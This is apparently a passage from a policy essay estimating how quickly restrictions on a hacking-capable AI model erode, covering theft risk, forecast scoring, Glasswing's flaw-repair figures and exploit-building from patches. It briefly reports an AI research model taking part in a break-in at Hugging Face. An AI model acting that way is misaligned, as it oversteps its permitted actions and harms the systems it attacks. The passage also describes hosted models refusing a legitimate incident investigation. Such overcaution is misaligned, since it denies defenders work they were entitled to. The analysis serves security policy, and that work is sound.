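The restriction's half-life is $0.693/2.13$ years, or about 3.9 months, and its chance of lasting a year is $e^{-2.13}$, about 12%. The 12% is also the product of three probabilities: a 25% chance that an equally capable open-weight model takes more than a year to appear, a 50% chance that the developer waits that long to widen access, and a 95% chance of no theft in that time.

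The combined estimate is shorter than the six months for the fastest route alone, because another route sometimes ends the restriction first. On these inputs, an open-weight model ends it 65% of the time, the developer 33% and a thief about 2%.

The six-month median fits the measurements of open-weight hacking ability, since Barry puts the lag at 6 to 7 months and AISI at 4 to 7. The 12-month median is closer to a guess. OpenAI took 175 days to open DALL-E 2 to everyone and 525 to open GPT-3. That averages about a year, but it is only two models from one company. Opening a model to everyone counts only if it includes the restricted ability, so Anthropic's release of Fable 5 with hacking requests blocked would not have ended this restriction.

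The sum excludes leaked accounts because each one gives access to only a few people and the company can close it. If the end point were the first unauthorised use, leaks would contribute the most to the sum. With 5,000 authorised people, each with a 0.1% chance per year of leaking access, leaks would add 5.0 per year to the hazard, and the half-life would drop to about 35 days.

### What is known about weight theft

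The 5% is the weakest input because nobody has a record of thefts to calculate a rate from. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways an attacker could reach a model's weights and sets out five levels of protection. It concludes that protecting weights from the most capable states would need much more investment over the following years, but it does not estimate how often attackers succeed.

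The absence of known thefts gives a crude upper limit on the theft rate. OpenAI has hosted closed models since 2020, and Anthropic and Google since 2023, which makes roughly 14 company-years. None of the three has publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. With no events in 14 company-years, a common statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at $3/14$, or 0.21 thefts per company per year, equivalent to a 19% annual chance of at least one. That record is also consistent with an annual chance of 5% or 1%, and it would not include thefts a company never noticed.

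The past may also understate the risk. *Claude Mythos #2*, thezvi's blog post, quotes the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who called Mythos the first model whose theft by an adversary would feel like a major event and expected adversaries to keep trying until they succeeded. Two incidents this year show how security can fail at the leading companies. Anthropic revealed Mythos two weeks early through a misconfigured content system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In July, according to Commey, an OpenAI research model under evaluation took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, so the possible thieves now include AI agents. Nobody has reported that either incident exposed a closed model's weights.

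The right figure depends on which event is being forecast. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the model would become generally available only if the thief published it. If one thief in four did so, a 5% chance of theft would mean a 1.25% chance of general availability. For a forecast of when a hostile state gets the model, the theft itself is the event that matters, and 5% may be too low.

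Theft also deserves more attention than its 2% share of endings suggests, because it could do much more damage. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, guessed that publishing Mythos's weights early this year would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that a public hosted version with hurried safeguards would have caused tens of billions. Greenblatt had low confidence in both guesses and said he is not a security expert.

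### Correcting the first weeks

A constant hazard overstates the chance that rivals catch up early. With a six-month median, it implies an 11% chance in the first month, although no measurement of hacking ability this year has shown a lag much below four months.

A simple correction is to assume that no open-weight model can catch up for the first three months. To keep the median at six months, half of the catch-ups must happen in the next three months, which requires a hazard of $0.693/0.25$, or 2.77 a year, from month three on. The other two routes are unchanged.

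| Time since launch | Still in force, constant hazard | Still in force, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 94% |
| 3 months | 59% | 83% |
| 6 months | 34% | 34% |
| 9 months | 20% | 14% |
| 12 months | 12% | 6% |
| Half-life | 3.9 months | 4.7 months |

The minimum delay makes the restriction look much safer in its first three months and weaker after six. A company planning a 90-day repair programme would badly underestimate its chance of finishing before the restriction ends if it used the constant version, which gives 59%, compared with 83% with the minimum delay.

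An easy mistake here is to add the three months and leave the later hazard at 1.386. That moves the median for catching up from six months to nine, and the half-life of the whole restriction to 5.9 months. The forecaster meant to change only the shape of the estimate, but has also changed how fast rivals are expected to catch up.

The right minimum probably varies by model. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between open and closed models repeatedly widens when one laboratory makes an advance, then closes as others work out what it did. If so, a restriction that begins just after a breakthrough should stay effective longer than one that begins after rivals have learned the method.

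### Changing the inputs

The table returns to the constant-hazard version and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Half-life | Chance of lasting a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 months | 12% |
| Open-weight equal, median 3 months | 2.4 months | 3% |
| Open-weight equal, median 12 months | 5.8 months | 24% |
| Developer opens, median 6 months | 2.9 months | 6% |
| Developer opens, median 24 months | 4.7 months | 17% |
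| Theft, 1% a year | 4.0 months | 12% |
| Theft, 20% a year | 3.6 months | 10% |

The half-life depends most on the speed of open-weight developers, so a forecaster with limited time should focus on estimating that speed. Multiplying the chance of theft by 20 shortens the half-life by less than two weeks. Even if the developer promised never to open the model, the half-life would rise only to 5.8 months, because rivals would still be catching up.

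The sum also assumes that the routes are independent, and in AI they often are not. Stable Diffusion's release, for example, may have hastened the opening of DALL-E 2. When one route often follows another, adding their hazards counts some of the risk twice and makes the estimated half-life too short. In the extreme case, where a developer opens its model only after a rival has published an equal one, the developer's route adds nothing and the half-life is again 5.8 months. A fair estimate for the example is therefore four to six months, even if the forecaster is sure of every input.

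### Whether defenders finish first

The total so far does not distinguish between groups. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives each group its own rate, because groups obtain substitutes at different speeds. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so although a state laboratory and a hobbyist gained access to its weights on the same day, only the laboratory could use them.

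Commey also derives the chance that chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers get a substitute and before the scheduled release. Let $\mu$ be the rate at which defenders finish, $\lambda$ the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and $\tau$ the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish around time $t$ while attackers still have nothing is $\mu e^{-\mu t} \times e^{-\lambda t}$. Adding this up from the start of the window to $\tau$ gives

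$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right)$$

The table applies the formula to the worked example, with $\lambda = 2.13$ and a one-year window. The last column uses the three-month minimum delay instead of a constant hazard.

| Defenders' rate $\mu$ | Average time to finish | Chance of finishing first | With the minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 a year | 4.8 months | 53% | 61% |
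| 0.5 a year | 24 months | 18% | 19% |

The minimum delay helps fast defenders and does almost nothing for slow ones, who are still working long after it has passed.

A longer window adds little to the chance of success. For defenders with $\mu = 2.5$, that chance is 49% with a six-month window, 53% with a one-year window, and 54% with an unlimited one. Doubling the defenders' speed raises the one-year figure to 70%. In a harsher example from Commey, with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 4$, the chance is 11% with a one-year window, and a longer window would not noticeably raise it.

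The $\lambda$ of 2.13 counts the developer's own opening of the model as one of the events that arm attackers. If the developer opens the model only with effective safeguards, attackers gain little from it, and $\lambda$ falls to 1.44. The chances then rise to 62% for fast defenders and 22% for slow ones.

The slow rate looks closer to the truth for most organisations. In April, David Lindner of Contrast Security pointed out that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, adding that companies have many known flaws they never fix. The 99% is weak evidence about speed because the software makers had only just heard of the flaws. Anthropic planned to publish full details of each flaw 135 days after reporting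 it privately, according to thezvi. That is close to the 146 days that defenders with $\mu = 2.5$ take on average, but a published fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concluded some months later that AI had sped up finding flaws but not repairing them.

Commey's formula assumes that the company keeps to its announced schedule, hazards stay constant, no single event speeds up several groups at once, and a substitute is either adequate or useless. It uses one random time for the whole deployment, although in practice a bank may finish in a month and a small hospital may never finish. The formula leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders, which makes it too optimistic. But it also leaves out protection built by defenders outside the programme who find their own substitutes, so it can understate the benefit of waiting.

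Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute and how long defenders take to get working protection once they have a model. AISI's lag can't replace the first of these, because a model's release date is not the day a given attacker can use it. Commey suggests recording four dates for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and the day each group of users has it running. The first three dates are usually public, but almost nobody records the fourth.

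### Scoring the forecasts of April 2026

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April, several people publicly predicted how soon others would have something similar. We can check their forecasts against dated results, which is rarely possible for this kind of judgement.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Lindner expected China to have a version in five or six months and an open-source one to exist within a year or two. thezvi collected several more forecasts, including one by the business professor Ethan Mollick and the median on the prediction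 market Manifold.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened, counted from 7 April | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos | Open-weight models catch up at finding bugs in about 6 months | GLM-5.3 weights at 4.7 months | Close, slightly slow |
| Mollick | Attackers widely have the ability in 6 to 9 months at most | Downloadable models at 4.7 and 6.9 months | Right |
| Lindner | China has a version in 5 to 6 months | GLM-5.3 hosted at 4.2 months | Close, slightly slow |
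| Lindner | Open-source version within 1 to 2 years | 4.7 to 6.9 months | Far too slow |
| Graham | Similar models from other companies in 6 to 18 months | 4.2 to 6.9 months | Right only at the low end |
| Ball | Generally available in 1 to 2 years | 4.7 to 6.9 months | Far too slow |
| thezvi | The longer part of Ball's range for models from outside the leading US companies | 4.7 to 6.9 months | Far too slow |
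| Manifold median | Public release of Mythos around 1 September | Fable 5 on 9 June, with hacking blocked | Nearly 3 months late, if Fable 5 counts |

The earlier date in each pair is for GLM-5.3, and the later, stricter one is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model that AISI found to match Mythos 5. By the stricter date, Stamos's six-month forecast was about a month too short for attacks as a whole, but it covered only finding bugs.

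Ball also made a much faster forecast in *Mythos and "New Sages Unrivalled"* (2026), predicting that two or three American companies would have the capability within about six weeks. The forecast was right about large simulated attacks and probably wrong about exploits. Soon afterwards, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos. But Epoch AI later explained that some early comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at writing exploits than GPT-5.5.

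The answer also depended on when someone checked. In late June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms had found GLM-5.2 level with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. A month later, NIST's exploit-writing test still put Kimi K3 far behind the top US models. A forecaster who relied on the June result would have declared the restriction over too early, while one who relied on the July result would have expected it to last well into 2027. Three weeks after the NIST test, a different company from Kimi K3's developer released GLM-5.3. When the restriction ends depends on the best open-weight model from any developer, so one weak model is little evidence of the date.

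Mythos's lead lasted only five to seven months, although it was large by Epoch AI's estimate. The slow forecasts were sensible, since thezvi expected Mythos to be unusually hard to copy because training it took so much computing and its practical lead was larger than it looked. Distillation may partly explain why the lead was so short. One of the two security firms suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would have let it avoid some of the training cost. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

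All of these forecasts concern one model, so they are really one test of how fast rivals move, and a single surprise such as GLM-5.3 made several of them wrong together. None of the individuals gave a probability or said which test would settle the question, so some of the results above depend on the choice of date. Still, the misses on open-weight models were nearly all in the same direction. Using Ball's one to two years in the worked example as an 18-month median, with the other inputs unchanged, would have given a half-life of 6.9 months and a 30% chance of lasting a year, instead of 3.9 months and 12%.

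## Slowing the erosion and deciding when to lift the restriction

A gatekeeper who expects a restriction to last four to six months, as in the worked example, can try to make it last longer or get more done in that time. Eventually the restriction will burden legitimate users more than it hinders attackers, so the gatekeeper also needs a way to tell when that happens.

### What slows each route

| How access gets out | Measure most likely to slow it | Evidence |
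|---|---|---|
| Authorised holders pass it on | Fewer holders | GPT-2's four partners are not known to have leaked it; Stable Diffusion leaked within a week of going to about 1,000 researchers |
| Outsiders use shared or stolen logins | Monitoring and fast revocation | Intruders kept using Mythos Preview for about two weeks in April, until somebody noticed |
| Someone steals the file | Hosting, with few copies | No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights |
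| Rivals build an equal | Control of a scarce input | Control of bomb material has held against terrorists for about 80 years; the basic design stayed secret for 21 at most |
| People improve a public model | Delayed release of its weights | Weak, with delays of about two weeks so far |
| Criminals keep using leaked copies | Legal action against servers they depend on | Use of Cobalt Strike fell, though many criminals probably switched tools |

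Reducing the number of people with access has the most predictable effect. If leaks are independent, halving that number doubles the median wait for the first leak. But fewer defenders then benefit from the model, unless they can do so without using it themselves. For example, a few closely watched specialists could use the model to test other organisations' defences. Anthropic's August scheme similarly sends customers a list of their own security flaws without letting them use Mythos directly.

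For AI, the scarce input is computing power. Its cost was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, but that cost fell steeply within two years. Limits on chips can slow a rival who is still training a model, but they do much less once someone has published an equally capable one, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

A newer measure is to delay the release of a model's weights while security partners use the model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The website noze dates the release of those weights to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline. That would make the delay 11 days instead of 14, and the first downloadable rival to Mythos Preview would come 140 days after Mythos Preview's launch instead of 143. A delay this short helps only if the partners already know what to repair. Defenders who need 4.8 months on average, the faster group in the worked example,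 would have about a 9% chance of finishing even in the full 14 days.

Speeding up the defenders usually helps more than slowing the attackers. Under the formula for defenders finishing first, doubling the speed of that faster group raised their chance from 53% to 70%. With the developer's own plans unchanged, slowing rivals would produce the same gain only if the median time for an open-weight model to catch up rose from six months to more than three years, which no measure in the table is likely to achieve.

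### What Project Glasswing did with its head start

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early use of Mythos Preview, and they found flaws very quickly. Anthropic reported on 22 May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By October the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said that more than 33,000 verified flaws had so far been rated high or critical, and that it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

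Repairs are harder to count. Partners fix their own software without necessarily announcing it, so outsiders can follow only the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. These are the main figures for early November:

| Open-source flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had checked | 6,376, of which 94.2% were valid |
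| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Reported flaws that Anthropic knew maintainers had fixed | 629 |
| Flaws that Anthropic's public ledger listed as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the 217 total and pointed out that the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings since 8 September but only 15 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard (2026) is higher because it includes every fix that maintainers published, whether or not they answered the report. The 629 is the better measure of repair, and it means that maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were probably recent, so the share may rise. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a reason to stress the failures, while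 Anthropic has a reason to play them down.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was sceptical for another reason. In June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. The public ledger Anthropic launched in May partly answers this complaint for open-source software, but nobody outside the programme can check the much larger total from the partners.

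Volunteer maintainers could not keep up with the reports of flaws. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

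Some of the reports also wasted the maintainers' time. Of 34 reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, the curl project had rejected 19, judged six to be minor and not yet assessed nine, according to VulnCheck. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public because it was receiving so many, according to KIberblick. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

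Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, got more from its early access. It fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that its engineers had built their own system for directing the models and tried it first with Opus 4.6, which found many previously unknown flaws. Part of the benefit therefore came from engineering that most volunteer projects cannot afford, and part did not require a restricted model.

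### A published fix is not yet protection

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview's first demonstration attack on a Windows flaw took 31 minutes. Organisations take much longer to install a fix, because they often have to test it first and shut systems down.

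By October an open-weight model could do similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each version of Firefox came out, including fixes Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Someone who merely visited the attacker's web page would have lost a file from their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing to build, and the fastest took 12 hours.

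The $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment. They spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome browser, where every attack failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so the next attack should be harder.

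Even so, the result changes when defenders can consider a flaw repaired. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but the attacks took less than two days to build. A forecaster who counts a flaw as repaired on the day its fix appears will overestimate how many people the head start protected. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them and to shorten the wait before release.

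### Defenders the gate kept out

Hugging Face had the opposite problem in July, when AI agents broke into its systems. To reconstruct the attack, its security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it first sent this material to leading hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

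The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, ran it on its own computers, and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company. The refusals probably did Hugging Face little harm, since it had the hardware and staff to run a very large model, while a small hospital would have neither.

Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before an incident happens, but it did not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards. Applying early for vetted access would serve the same purpose, since Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is too long to wait during a break-in.

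In this case, the restriction hindered legitimate users more than attackers, who could use any model they had stolen or downloaded. When Ament and colleagues built their Firefox attacks three months later, no company hosting GLM-5.3 refused a request. Gatekeepers rarely measure how much refusals like those in July hinder legitimate work. Commey recommends measuring this separately from how much a safeguard deters misuse, since a filter can do well on one and badly on the other.

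### Whether to adapt, favour defenders or keep control

Helen Toner argued in 2025 that AI abilities will spread anyway and that policy should focus on using the time before they do. AISI similarly treats the gap it measures as time in which people with access to closed models can act. The record of 2026 supports Toner on timing, but the assumption that society will use the gap is weaker. Glasswing's best-equipped partners used it, while most software users could not.

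A 2025 proposal for differential access, which means giving defenders better AI than attackers have, responds to a failure to use the time that restrictions provide. Developers usually ask what harm a capability could do but seldom ask which defenders could safely use it. Withholding it from everyone leaves defenders exposed to adversaries who steal a strong model or build their own. The proposal therefore recommends choosing defenders by how securely they can handle the capability and how many other people depend on them. Even under its strictest option, some defenders would get access.

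These two criteria often conflict. A large software company meets both, but a rural water utility may be critical to thousands of people and have no security staff. The proposal would support such organisations through suppliers and outside services. That can work for software that others maintain, but a utility may still need help installing the fixes.

Toh and Jain argue for lasting control of the most capable systems. They would let people download modest models freely, ask users of more capable ones to register, and never publish the weights of the top tier. They also propose a limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system. In their view, losing control of published weights matters more when the worst possible misuse would do more harm. If one misuse could kill a great many people, even a restriction that will eventually fail may be worth keeping for as long as it lasts.

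The disagreement with Toner is mostly about replication. Lasting control is plausible where the capability also needs a scarce material, as nuclear weapons do, or where very few developers can develop it. Control fails if one developer outside the system publishes an equal model. Toh and Jain want an international body, modelled on the organisation that publishes the internet's technical standards, to set the tiers. Engineers follow those voluntary standards because their products would not work together otherwise. A company that wants to publish a powerful model has no similar reason to comply with the tiers.

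Another worry is that companies control who gets protected. When Anthropic picked about 50 organisations in April, it also decided whose software would get its strongest tool first. It had a sound reason, because those organisations maintain code that billions of people use, but nobody outside the company had agreed the criteria. Commey notes that controlled access can concentrate power in the provider, expose users' requests to it, and exclude people by price or eligibility.

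Giving the decision to a government does not remove the problem. The June export order cut off American defenders along with everyone else for 19 days. Toh and Jain recommend that independent evaluators check a developer's claims against published criteria, because developers judge themselves quickly but without verification, and regulators are slow. A smaller step would be for the company to publish its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

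### Signs that a restriction is spent

| Sign | The Mythos restriction in early December 2026 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Black-market prices fall | No published price for a vetted account | The seller may be supplying a weaker model |
| A public model is equally good | Yes for simulated attacks; less clear for writing exploits | The test may have become too easy |
| More people use the capability outside the gate than inside | Probably | Downloads are not users |

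A falling price usually means that the product has become easier to supply, but it can also mean that buyers have found something better. For a vetted account, either would suggest that the restriction is losing its effect. Prices can be compared over time only if the product stays the same, just as the price of methamphetamine is informative only alongside its purity.

Evidence that a public model is equally capable is the most useful of the three, partly because outsiders can check it. Anthropic itself conceded much of the point in test results that Abdullahi (2026) reported on 2 October in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Anthropic opened Mythos to individual defenders on 6 October, but the timing may be a coincidence, because its announcement described the wider programme as a way to get its strongest tools to defenders.

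A rough comparison supports the same conclusion. Glasswing would give about 5,000 people access if every organisation filled its places, while Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month. If only one in 80 of those downloads led to a working copy, GLM-5.3 would gain more users in a month than Glasswing has places. GLM-5.3 is weaker than the newest Mythos models, though, so it is an adequate substitute only for some purposes.

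Commey's model offers a way to weigh these signs. For a chosen period, releasing the model is worthwhile if

$$\phi_D\,\Delta C_D > \phi_S\,\Delta C_S + \phi_O\,\Delta C_O + I$$

Here $\Delta C$ is the expected capability that release adds for defenders ($D$), sophisticated attackers ($S$) and casual attackers ($O$), beyond what they would have obtained anyway. Each $\phi$ is the good or harm that a group does with each unit of capability, and $I$ is the loss from being unable to take the model back.

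With Commey's baseline rates and equally useful access, release adds 0.50 units for defenders after a year, 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and about 1 for casual ones. If each unit does as much harm when attackers have it as good when defenders do, release causes about 1.39 in harm and 0.50 in benefit. If casual attackers do only a tenth as much harm per unit, harm and benefit are almost equal, before counting $I$. The result therefore depends heavily on casual attackers, who have the fewest other routes to access. Once they can cheaply rent an equally capable open-weight model, release adds little for them, and most of the case for restriction disappears.

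### Setting the triggers in advance

A gatekeeper should write down the conditions for reviewing a restriction before imposing it. Once the restriction is in place, the company may be earning money from exclusivity or losing sales because of it, and either can bias its judgement. The triggers below would suit a hosted hacking model, but their thresholds are proposals that no programme has tested.

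| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Ninety days pass | The gatekeeper publishes its reasons for continuing, or the restriction lapses |
| An open-weight model comes within an agreed margin on an agreed test | Admit every verified defender and warn the rest |
| Somebody steals or leaks the weights | Tell defenders the same day, and plan as though attackers have the model |
| Accounts leak twice by the same route | Close that route before admitting anyone else |
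| Refusals of legitimate work pass an agreed number | Widen access for that kind of work |
| An agreed share of users have installed the repairs | Lift the restriction |

The review is set at 90 days because the estimates in the worked example, which assume a three-month minimum before rivals catch up, have 83% of such restrictions still in force at three months and 34% at six. A first review at six months would therefore usually come too late. The margin on the test matters because a well-funded group could close a small gap privately by training the public model further.

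The response should also depend on whether the gatekeeper can reverse it. A company can open a hosted model to more people and close it again if misuse rises, but it cannot withdraw published weights. It can keep the option of reversing its decision for longer by opening hosted access first and publishing weights only after a period without serious misuse. It can also keep some safeguards after lifting a restriction, such as having the public model refuse requests that have little defensive value.

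### An orderly ending: civilian GPS

The United States ended one restriction in roughly this way. Global Positioning System (GPS) receivers work out their location using signals from US military satellites. From March 1990 the military added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability, so that only receivers with military keys got full accuracy. Civilian positions could be wrong by about 100 metres.

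Workarounds spread during the 1990s. A station at a precisely surveyed spot could measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, cancelling errors that another part of the government was adding. The military had switched the errors off for much of the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991 because many of its soldiers carried civilian receivers.

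In March 1996 President Clinton committed the government to ending the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals within ten years, with annual reviews from 2000. After the first review, he announced on 1 May 2000 that the errors would stop that night, just over ten years after they began. Civilian accuracy improved to about 20 metres or better.

Workarounds were only part of the reason the government stopped adding errors to the civilian GPS signal. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal within a chosen region, which would protect it in a war without degrading the service for everybody else. The decision was also reversible at first, because the satellites could still add the errors. In September 2007, after seven years without the errors, the government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites without that ability.
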